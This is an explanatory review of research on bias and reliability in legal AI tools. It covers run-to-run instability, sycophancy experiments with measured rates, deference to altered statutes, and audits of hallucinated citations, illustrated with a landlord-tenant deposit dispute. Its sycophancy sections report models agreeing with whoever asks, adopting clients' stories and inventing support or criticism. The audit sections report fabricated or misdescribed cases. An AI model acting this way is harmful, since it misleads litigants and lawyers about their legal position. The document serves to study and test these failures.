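A model that follows precedent may still be unpredictable when precedent does not settle the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that three models gave inconsistent answers to many hard questions. They counted a question as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, an unusually large share of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers, so these models' answers varied less than their high rates of instability suggest.

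A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. One question was whether a limit on commercial speech was broader than necessary. All three models sometimes decided that it was and sometimes that it was not. The legal test is vague enough to support both answers, and the judges in the real case also disagreed.

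These results are compatible with Posner and Saran's. Posner and Saran deliberately made precedent favor one side, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that had split a panel of judges. A tool might therefore be dependable when the deposit statute clearly settles the dispute, and close to random when the law is less clear, such as on whether a text message counts as a forwarding address. Disputes that people take to court are more likely to involve unclear law.

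Variation in a model's answers between runs does not by itself favor either party, but whoever controls the tool can exploit it. A landlord's lawyer could ask for a prediction ten times and show the tenant only the three that favor the landlord. A tenant who doesn't know that the answers vary might accept a poor settlement. Reporting the result of many runs, such as "the landlord won 3 of 10", would prevent this.

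Different models were also unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, and one model's stability on a question did little to predict another's. If two models each give a stable answer and the answers agree, that is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out a leaning that both models share.

### Governments against individuals

Every criminal case sets the state against an individual, so the studies of guilty bias are also evidence on whether models favor the government over the people it accuses. They are a poor guide to civil disputes over taxes, immigration or welfare benefits, because the training text and the burdens of proof are different. In a tax dispute, the taxpayer often has to show that the government's assessment is wrong. None of the experiments above reports separate results for these civil disputes.

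Existing data would support a first test on disputes between a government agency and an individual. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told o1 to keep the names of government agencies when it changed the other names in their 500 cases, so an evaluator can pick out these disputes. The collection includes Social Security and immigration cases, and all three models were unstable on some of them. At least one of Suttle and Lillis's cases also has the British Home Secretary, the minister responsible for immigration, as a party.

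The evaluator could then compare the model's decisions with the court's in the same cases. Suppose the court ruled for the government in 60 of 100 disputes and the model did so in 72. Both decided the same disputes, so the difference can't come from the government having stronger cases in one set. It could still come from o1's summaries, which may have stated the government's arguments more persuasively than the individuals'. Lawyers could check a sample of the summaries for this.

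A difference of 12 cases would also not prove the model wrong, because these were split decisions and another panel of judges might have ruled for the government more often. A stricter test would change only the party's identity. Some employment rules apply equally to public agencies and private companies, so an evaluator could replace the agency with a company and leave the rest of the dispute unchanged. If the employee then won more often, the model would be favoring the government for a reason the law does not recognize.

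## Experiments on agreement with whoever is asking

A judge model gets both parties' arguments, but a research tool usually gets input from only one party, who already has a view of the case. A sycophantic tool agrees with whichever party is asking. Few experiments on sycophancy concern law, so most of the rates below come from experiments on factual questions and personal quarrels.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

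Developers usually train chat models partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly and the chat model will learn to agree.

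Researchers began to measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, in 2022. Perez and colleagues opened their prompts with a description of the user, such as a 38-year-old doctoral student at MIT, and checked whether the answers shifted to suit that person, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues recount in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025). In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that models gave up correct answers under pressure from the user, and that both people and reward models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some sycophantic behaviors grow stronger after training on preferences. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that more preference data can't solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the chosen one was better or only more agreeable.

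More recent evidence suggests that human choices are a weaker cause than this account implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three public collections of such choices. In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one.

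Developers also use AI models to grade answers during training, and their grading instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write instructions for rewarding values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions favored answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. A small Llama model trained to satisfy 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite values. The researchers picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Still, a vendor that trains a legal tool to be "supportive of the client" should check what its grader rewards.

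### How often models agree with the user

The best-known measurement is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and became surer that they were right. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model still made people's choices more accurate on average.

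The *Science* study included GPT-4o and other models that are now old. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with messages designed to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so a finding about one product is weak evidence about another.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, effectively ran a mirrored test outside law. They took 1,000 quarrels from the same forum and used two versions of each, one told by the person the forum had judged not at fault and one by the opponent. The model had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault". The table gives the share of quarrels in which the model told both people they were not at fault, first for the developer interface and then for the consumer app.

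| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models were about twice as sycophantic in the app, and DeepSeek's was about half as sycophantic. The experiment can't show why, but apps often come with hidden instructions about tone.

### Separating sycophancy from side bias

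Suppose a tool tells the plaintiff in a dispute that the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning, and tells the defendant that the defendant has a 65% chance. The two forecasts contradict each other because they add up to 135%. To compare them, express both as the plaintiff's chance, which is 70% when the plaintiff asks and 35% when the defendant asks. Then:

sycophancy part = (70 − 35) / 2 = 17.5 points

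midpoint = (70 + 35) / 2 = 52.5%

Each party heard a forecast 17.5 points better than the midpoint. The midpoint still contains both the merits and any side bias, so the evaluator has to subtract the merits:

side part = midpoint − plaintiff's chance on the merits

If experienced lawyers put the plaintiff's chance at 50%, the side part is 2.5 points in the plaintiff's favor. If they put it at 60%, the side part is −7.5 points, and the tool favors the defendant even though it gave the plaintiff the higher number. An evaluator therefore needs to know the merits to measure side bias, but not to measure sycophancy. In an evenly balanced case, a purely sycophantic tool might give each party a 67.5% chance of winning, which makes the side part zero.

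This split assumes that the tool shifts its forecast equally toward whichever party is asking. In the evenly balanced case, it might instead have added 20 points for the plaintiff and 15 for the defendant, which would produce the same two forecasts. Asking again as a mediator with no client would help distinguish the two explanations. A forecast of 50% would mean that the tool shifts further for plaintiffs than for defendants, while 52.5% would mean that it leans toward plaintiffs whoever asks. Both count as side bias because plaintiffs get the better forecast relative to the merits, but a vendor would look for the cause in a different place for each.

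Forecasts vary from run to run, so the evaluator should average the sycophancy part over many disputes and keep its sign. Averaging its size without the sign would make a tool look sycophantic even if its forecasts only varied at random. Doing the arithmetic in logits, as in the section on test design, is also safer, because a forecast that starts at 95% can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

The same split works when a tool only names a winner. Suppose that in 40 of 100 disputes it tells both parties they will win, in 5 it tells both they will lose, in 35 it names the plaintiff to both, and in 20 it names the defendant to both. The tool then names the plaintiff in 75 disputes when the plaintiff asks and in 40 when the defendant asks. Half the difference is again 17.5 points, and the midpoint is 57.5%. The rates in the table above correspond only to the 40 disputes in which both parties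 were told they would win. Klem and Peters have released their data, so someone could count the other outcomes too.

### Adopting a client's story and inventing support for it

The most direct evidence from legal work comes from *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates client consultations. It is based on 461 published court opinions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from US federal courts. For each case, legal experts described in everyday language what one party believed, and also recorded what the court found. One model plays the client and answers only from the party's beliefs. The model being tested interviews this client for up to ten turns, then writes a memo analyzing the case. A panel of other models scores the interview and the memo against both versions of the facts.

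*Fact coverage* measures how many of the facts the model collected, whether or not it understood them. *Fact resolution* measures how many it carried into the memo and corrected where the court record differed from the client's account. *Fidelity* measures whether the consultation supports what the memo claims. A memo that simply adopts the client's story will have high coverage and low resolution. One that makes up evidence for the client will have low fidelity. These are the scores, out of 1, for five of the 26 models:

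| Model | Fact coverage | Fact resolution | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.841 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score for legal reasoning, but it was only 0.562. Grok 4.1 Fast collected nearly as many facts but corrected far fewer, and more of its claims had no support. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in law, came last on every measure. Its low resolution score isn't evidence of sycophancy, because it collected too few facts to have much of an account to accept.

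In one consultation about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for coverage and a perfect 1 for fidelity, but only 0.1 for fact resolution. It had accepted the client's theory that the employer underpaid wages, but had not checked whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. Nothing in the memo was invented, so it would have passed a check for hallucinations. In another case, a client gave short, evasive answers about a news report, and Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps by treating the report as fabricated, which was a stronger claim than the client had made.

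The gap between coverage and resolution is only a rough signal of sycophancy, since a model may also fail to correct a client's account because it doesn't know the law. A useful control would be to include clients whose mistaken beliefs hurt their own case, since a model that adopts those beliefs just as readily is gullible rather than sycophantic. The test also includes only one party per case, so it can't detect bias toward one side. Court opinions usually set out both parties' claims, so experts could write the opponent's beliefs from the same opinions and make the benchmark a mirrored test.

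The client's manner also mattered. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. Their performance dropped much less with clients who challenged the lawyer. If tenants are more often hesitant and landlords more often assertive, a tool with this weakness would serve tenants worse. That difference between tenants and landlords is a guess, because the experiment assigned every manner to every client.

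*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes another legal test, for tools that let lawyers rehearse before simulated judges. The advocate suddenly concedes a large part of the case to the other side, and a grading model checks whether the simulated judge remarks on the concession, as a real judge presumably would.

### Deference to misleading legal text

The pressure on a model can also come from the documents it is given. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, such as whether a later act repeals an earlier one. Models answered from memory, then with the genuine laws provided, and then with altered versions. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions, or added distracting material, so that the text pointed to a wrong answer without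 stating it. The prompt allowed the models to discount text that looked misleading.

| Model | From memory | Genuine text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

The two larger models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the altered text steered them to wrong answers. GPT-OSS 120B did much better on medical questions, where it still scored 54.8% with altered text, but Gemini fell to 18.8% on those too.

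Altering less of the text lowered scores less. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 35.7% when a fifth of the text was altered and 14.8% when all of it was. Both scores were below the 53.9% it achieved with no documents. The altered text also misled some models less when the question asked for the wrong options instead of the right one. The researchers suggest that looking for falsehoods disrupts a tendency to agree with the text, but they did not test this as a remedy.

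Despite the paper's title, no user expressed an opinion in this experiment, so it doesn't measure sycophancy as defined here. Legal research tools are also supposed to answer from the laws they retrieve, and few lawyers would want one that answered from its training data instead. Llama 3.1 8B was least affected by the altered text, but it also gained less from the genuine text than the other two models in the table. The result matters for side bias because research tools often read documents that one party wrote. If the landlord's brief misstates when an amendment took effect, a tool that reads the brief could repeat the error to anyone who asks.

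### How the wording of a claim changes agreement

When lawyers ask a tool a question, they usually hint at the answer they want. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 21 ways of adding such a hint to about 42,000 factual questions. All 14 open-weight models were less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer and more accurate when the user suggested the right one.

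Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most when the prompt presented the opinion as shared. When it said "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, average accuracy fell to 28%, which was 29 percentage points below the score with no suggestion. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Users who said they weren't very sure had the least influence. Claiming to be an expert, or telling the model that the user would evaluate its answer, made hardly any difference compared with other wordings of the same kind.

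The finding could matter to lawyers, who often write "we" on behalf of a client or a firm. But part of the effect may be an artifact, because someone who says "we think the answer is X" and then asks what "we" think has already supplied the answer. A model that repeats it may just be answering the question as worded. The questions also had short, definite answers, such as names and places. The wording might matter more on unsettled points of law, which lack such definite answers.

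### When agreement is reasonable

Batzner and colleagues question whether these experiments measure sycophancy. Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" when a study involves no people. The *Science* study partly answers this criticism, because it assigned each of its 2,405 participants either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies and asked them to rate those replies.

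Researchers also disagree about which behaviors to count. The forum quarrels come from ELEPHANT, a test that Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Social Sycophancy* (2025). Besides taking the user's side, it counts emotional reassurance, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats warmth as a fault. It reports that deliberately cold replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. The measure of indirect language would cause trouble in law, because an honest memo about an unsettled question has to hedge. The automatic grading is also unreliable. In Klem and Peters' sample, GPT-4o graded 53% of replies as accepting the user's framing, while two human annotators graded 31% and 36% that way. Klem and Peters' figures for how often a model tells both opponents "not at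 fault" avoid this problem because they need no grader.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a narrower definition of sycophancy. A response is sycophantic only if the user expresses or implies a view and the model, in moving toward it, becomes less accurate, reasons less independently or leaves out a correction that the user needed. Under this definition, a sympathetic memo that tells the tenant the claim is weak would not be sycophantic.

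The most basic objection is that a model should sometimes change its answer because of what a user says. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy on factual questions comes more from giving the user's word too much weight as evidence than from a wish to please. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. All four followed wrong claims from experts and reference works more often than wrong claims from the user. When a user and a reliable source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the aim is to please the user in the conversation. This result doesn't rule out training as a cause, however, since a model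 that learned to agree during training might keep doing so whoever reads the answer.

This objection affects how to run a mirrored test. If the tenant says the landlord received the text message and the landlord says it never arrived, two different forecasts may both be reasonable. The forum quarrels have the same weakness. In one, a teenager complains that a parent went to a sports bar without making dinner, while the parent describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. Some of the verdicts that cleared both sides may therefore be fair responses to different stories. To isolate sycophancy, an evaluator should give the tool identical facts and change only who is asking and what that person hopes to hear.

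### Tested ways to reduce sycophancy

The simplest remedy is to leave the opinion out of the question. The claim-framing results support this, because models were more accurate with no suggestion than with a wrong one. A landlord's lawyer would ask "Does a four-day delay forfeit the right to keep the deposit?" instead of "We think four days is harmless, don't we?" The drawback is that a correct suggestion would have improved accuracy. If the lawyer needs to mention an argument, attributing it to someone else may make the model less likely to adopt it, since Shapira and colleagues found that models followed unsupported claims less often when they came from a neutral third party than from the user.

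Indirect evidence suggests that hiding who the user is may reduce agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before each message. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A legal tool that stores the fact that a user represents landlords could leave it out when forecasting an outcome or summarizing a case, but not when drafting a brief. None of the experiments here hid which party to a lawsuit the user represents, so the size of the benefit in legal work is unknown.

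When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models followed the user's suggestions less often, but they also accepted corrections from reliable sources less often. The same pattern appeared in differences between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time and reliable sources' suggestions 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct, so a lower rate is not necessarily better. A legal tool with such an instruction might also ignore a lawyer who correctly says that the legislature amended the statute last month. Tests of any remedy should therefore include cases where the user is right.

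A lawyer can also ask for a forecast once from each party's position, in separate sessions, and average the two. In the earlier example, averaging 70% for the plaintiff with 65% for the defendant gives the plaintiff a 52.5% chance. Averaging removes flattery that is equal for both parties, but not bias toward one side. None of the experiments here tested this method on legal forecasts.

### Invented criticism

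Pushing a tool away from agreement can make it too critical. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, published in *Lawyers Weekly*, the lawyer Guttenbeil (2026) describes giving an AI strong documents and asking it to attack them. Almost every time, it made up weak points instead of finding real ones. This is one lawyer's experience, not a measurement. The invented criticism may also be another form of sycophancy, because the user had asked for faults.

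The mirrored test can also detect excessive pessimism. If the tool gives each party a 40% chance of winning when that party asks, the sycophancy part is (40 − 60) / 2, or −10 points. A negative average across many disputes would mean that the tool tends to give lower odds to whoever is asking. Forecasts won't reveal whether the tool invents flaws in documents, so an evaluator would also need to submit a brief for each party that experienced lawyers consider sound, and count the criticisms those lawyers reject. Inventing more flaws in tenants' briefs than in landlords' would be side bias.

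## Audits of legal research tools in use

Auditors ask a tool questions much as a lawyer would and check its answers against the law. Audits have produced the most widely quoted figures about legal AI, and audits of commercial products also test the search step that most of the experiments above leave out. But audits reveal little about side bias because the auditors counted errors without recording which party each error would help.

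### The first tests of general chatbots

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts. They sent four general-purpose models more than 800,000 queries about these cases, covering 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what it held. When a database recorded the right answer, they compared the model's answer with it and found error rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. For questions without a recorded answer, such as a case's central holding, they asked the model twice and counted an error if the two answers contradicted each other. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

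These rates are out of date, because the models are several generations old and answered from memory without a legal database. The pattern of errors may have lasted longer. The models did worse on trial court cases than on Supreme Court cases, worse on obscure cases than on famous ones, and worse on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases than on those from the later twentieth century. A tool with this pattern could favor one side if the parties rely on different kinds of authority. For example, tenants whose best case was decided last year would get less reliable help than landlords who rely on a famous older one.

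### How the best-known audit of commercial tools worked

Magesh and colleagues tested products that vendors had advertised as nearly or entirely free of hallucinations. They registered 202 questions in advance, so that they could not select questions that made the tools look bad, and ran them between March and May 2024. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about the law of a particular place or time, 30 about simple facts such as the year of a decision, and 22 with a false premise.

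The researchers wrote ten of the false-premise questions by picking real decisions at random, finding a judge's one-line summary of what each had held, and reversing it. They asked for a case that supported the reversed statement. In one question, they asked for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can recover attorney's fees. In ten others, they asked for support for absurd claims, such as that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from somebody's solar panels, and in two more they asked about a judge who never existed. A tool passed if it reported finding no such case or cited one that held the opposite.

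People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They first marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and a single false statement made it incorrect. They then checked whether the sources cited in a correct answer supported it. Incorrect answers and correct answers that their cited sources didn't support counted as hallucinations, while refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader reassessed 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85.4% of the time.

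| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The tools did best on the false-premise questions, and the researchers attributed few of the hallucinations to sycophancy. But each reversed holding in those questions would also help one kind of party. The one in the Colorado question, for instance, would help people without lawyers. Ten questions are too few to show whether a tool corrects false claims more readily when they favor one side, but an auditor could test this by asking about both the real holding and its reverse in many areas of law.

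A more serious problem for measuring side bias is that the grading rules counted an answer as correct if nothing in it was false, even if it left out relevant information. Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute asks about the landlord's late list. An answer that cites the 30-day deadline but omits the supreme court's decision excusing short delays would count as accurate. This rule is reasonable for a study of false statements, but some of the answers graded as accurate may have been one-sided.

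### Newer audits and current tools

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still quoted the range of 17% to 33% in 2026, but that range comes from tests of products from early 2024. The main later audit is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing which tool had produced them, and also scored answers by lawyers who had not used generative AI.

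When they gave an answer, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. These results don't show that error rates fell after 2024, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and used a different grading scale.

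The largest vendors, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, are also missing from the Vals AI benchmark. Legal IT Insider reported their absence in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* and asked both companies to explain it. Participants could withdraw before publication. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), vLex withdrew, saying the test did not suit its type of product. If vendors tend to withdraw when they expect low scores, the published average will be too high. A limited search found no independent audit of the versions of Westlaw and Lexis that lawyers use now.

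Vals AI's audit is limited in two ways as a test of whether tools favor one side. It did not test how well tools find sources to support a particular argument, the task where a tool would have the most opportunity to help one party more. Also, the firms that wrote the questions included Fisher Phillips and Ogletree Deakins, which represent employers in disputes with workers. Questions from one side's lawyers may miss a weakness that mainly affects the other side.

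Evidence on newer models is more scattered. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented or wrong citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In the Harvey tests that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

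### Four kinds of error and what catches them

The deposit dispute can illustrate the four main kinds of error. Three leave something false or outdated in the brief, while the fourth leaves no trace in it.

| Error | In the deposit dispute | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The brief cites a decision that no court issued | Looking up the citation |
| Misdescribed case | The brief claims that the supreme court excuses every short delay, although its decision covers only tenants who left no address | Reading the decision |
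| Overruled or outdated law | The brief relies on a 45-day deadline that the legislature has shortened to 30 | Checking the law's current status |
| Omitted adverse authority | The landlord's brief ignores a decision that a text message counts as an address | Searching from the tenant's side |

Software catches invented cases easily. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. Hicks explains that a match proves only that the case exists.

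Misdescribed cases take longer to catch because someone has to read them. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues print, the Westlaw tool wrote that Alaska's supreme court had ruled out damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis, when the court had reversed a lower court's ruling to that effect. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis often cited real cases for principles that the cases did not contain.

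Overruled law can be even harder to spot. Lexis+ AI described a California decision on car searches as good law and cited as support the case that had overruled it. The Westlaw tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was hiding citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard also removed the clue that would have led a lawyer to the mistake.

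A citation checker tests whether each citation in a brief is real, current and accurately described. It does not look for missing authority, so a brief can pass on every citation and still leave out the case that decides the dispute. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators examine the authority a tool omitted as well as what it offered.

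Automated graders have trouble with omissions too. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, includes a summary that correctly says a contract was void because one party lacked mental capacity, but omits the lower court's reasoning and the supreme court's explanation of why that party's signature did not settle the matter. A small Qwen model accepted the summary, but the legal expert did not. In medicine, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in models that grade clinical notes. The developers of one grader already in use had instructed it not to flag missing information, so part of the problem came from their choice.

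A missing authority can also lead a model to misdescribe another one. *Commit or Abstain?* used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each with several possible descriptions of what a cited case had held. In 1,670 of these passages, the researcher replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six generative models still picked a wrong description 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious of the probability-based models did so 30% of the time, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right description was available. If a tool's library lacks the tenant's best case, the tool may therefore present a real but irrelevant case as support.

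### How to measure omitted adverse authority

An auditor can use court opinions to list the authorities needed to check for omissions. The auditor picks disputes in which the court relied on one decisive case or statute, which helped the winner and hurt the loser. They then run each dispute as a mirrored test and check whether each party's memo mentions that authority.

Suppose an auditor does this with 100 disputes that tenants won. The tool mentions the decisive authority in 90 of the tenants' memos but only 70 of the landlords'. In 100 disputes that landlords won, it mentions the decisive authority in 90 of the landlords' memos and 85 of the tenants'. Losing landlords are therefore 20 percentage points less likely than their opponents to see the decisive authority, while losing tenants are only 5 points less likely, so landlords are more likely to go to court unprepared. Both memos in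 a dispute should contain the same authority, so this comparison is fair even if the authorities in one group of disputes are harder to find.

The measure can omit authorities that both parties' lawyers missed, because the opinion may not mention them. Experienced lawyers could independently research a sample of the disputes to estimate how often this happens.

### How equal accuracy can hide unequal harm

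None of the audits above sorts errors by the party they help. Dahl and colleagues break them down by court, region, prominence and year, Magesh and colleagues by type of question and likely cause, and Vals AI by type of question and number of jurisdictions. Two tools with the same accuracy could therefore treat the parties very differently, as in this example with invented figures:

| Questions (invented figures) | Errors by tool A | Errors by tool B |
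|---|---|---|
| 250 whose right answer favors the tenant | 50 (20%) | 85 (34%) |
| 250 whose right answer favors the landlord | 50 (20%) | 15 (6%) |
| All 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |

Both tools are 80% accurate. If every wrong answer favors the opposite party from the right answer, tool A's errors help landlords and tenants equally often, while tool B's errors help landlords 85 times and tenants 15 times. An audit that reported only overall accuracy would rate the two tools as equally good.

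Counting the errors that help each party could mislead an auditor. Suppose the right answer favors the tenant in 400 of 500 questions and the landlord in the other 100, and a tool gets 20% of each kind wrong. Then 80 errors help landlords and 20 help tenants, although the tool is equally reliable whichever party is in the right. The auditor has to compare error rates instead, which means recording whom the right answer favors in every question, including those the tool answered correctly.

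Magesh and colleagues planned to publish their questions, the tools' answers and the grades, which would be enough to attempt a re-analysis. Lawyers would have to judge which party the right answer helps, which party each false statement helps, and whether the mistake matters to the outcome. The lawyers should not know which tool wrote the answer, as with the briefs in a mirrored test. It would also be sensible to use lawyers from both sides of practice and report how often they agree.

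The examples that Magesh and colleagues print suggest that errors can be sorted by which side they help. The Westlaw tool claimed that a court had found a federal sentencing statute unconstitutional, which would help defendants. The Lexis error about car searches would help prosecutors, and the Westlaw error about misdiagnosis would help doctors against patients. Other mistakes, such as confusing two legal doctrines with similar names, help neither side. The researchers chose these errors as illustrations, so the examples cannot show which side the tools' errors favor overall.

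An answer may also contain two false statements that help opposite parties, so checking each claim separately would suit a re-analysis better than giving the whole answer one grade. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes recent work that takes this approach.

The existing sample is probably too small for a firm result, because a 17% error rate on 202 questions is only about 34 errors. Even if lawyers could tell which side each error favored, and equal numbers of right answers favored each side, the errors would have to split at least 24 to 10 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A useful audit would need many more questions, most of them about one kind of dispute.

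The *Large Legal Fictions* dataset is old but much larger. In one task, models had to say whether an appeals court affirmed or reversed the decision below. When a defendant has appealed a conviction, wrongly reporting that the court affirmed it helps the prosecution, and wrongly reporting a reversal helps the defense. Dahl and colleagues released the models' responses, so someone could select the criminal appeals and compare the two error rates. Rerunning the questions on current models would show whether any lean has persisted.

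### How the question changes which cases appear

Legal databases returned different cases for the same search even before generative AI. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart ran the same searches in six databases, including Westlaw, Lexis Advance and Google Scholar, and compared the top ten results. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. Mart did not compare results for opposing parties, but a landlord's lawyer and a tenant's lawyer who subscribed to different databases could have run the same search and started with different cases.

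Wording matters a lot because legal questions share few words with the law that answers them. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured the word overlap between questions and the passages that experts had matched to them. It was 0.07 for bar exam questions and 0.09 for housing questions, compared with 0.26 to 0.27 for two popular collections of general questions. Keyword search performed poorly on the legal questions. Adding a language model's reasoning about the question to the search improved the results.

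A party's account of a dispute affects the wording of its search query. A landlord's lawyer might search for cases "excusing late notice", while the tenant's lawyer searches for cases where a landlord "forfeited the deposit". Magesh and colleagues describe a bar exam question about an airline that wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. A lawyer for the victims' families who asked about the airline's negligence might have got better results from the same tool.

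*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* gives an example from criminal law. Prosecutors often use evidence rule 404(b) to bring in a defendant's other bad acts. Defense lawyers sometimes use it in reverse, to suggest that someone else committed the crime. A search for "reverse 404b" returned only the version that prosecutors typically use.

That study tested eight retrieval models on 170 real searches by public defenders. On average, the best model's top five results included only 37% of the relevant passages. Further training on existing legal datasets made retrieval worse, which suggests those datasets do not resemble what defenders look for. The study included no searches by prosecutors, so we don't know whether the models would have served prosecutors better.

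Some newer systems rewrite the question before they search. *LawCompass* (2026) uses a language model to add three to five related legal concepts while keeping the user's intent, then searches with both versions. This could help a tenant who has never heard of "substantial compliance". However, if the user wants support for the landlord, a rewrite that preserves this intent will also preserve the slant. A developer could make the tool more likely to find adverse authority by adding a search written from the opponent's point of view.

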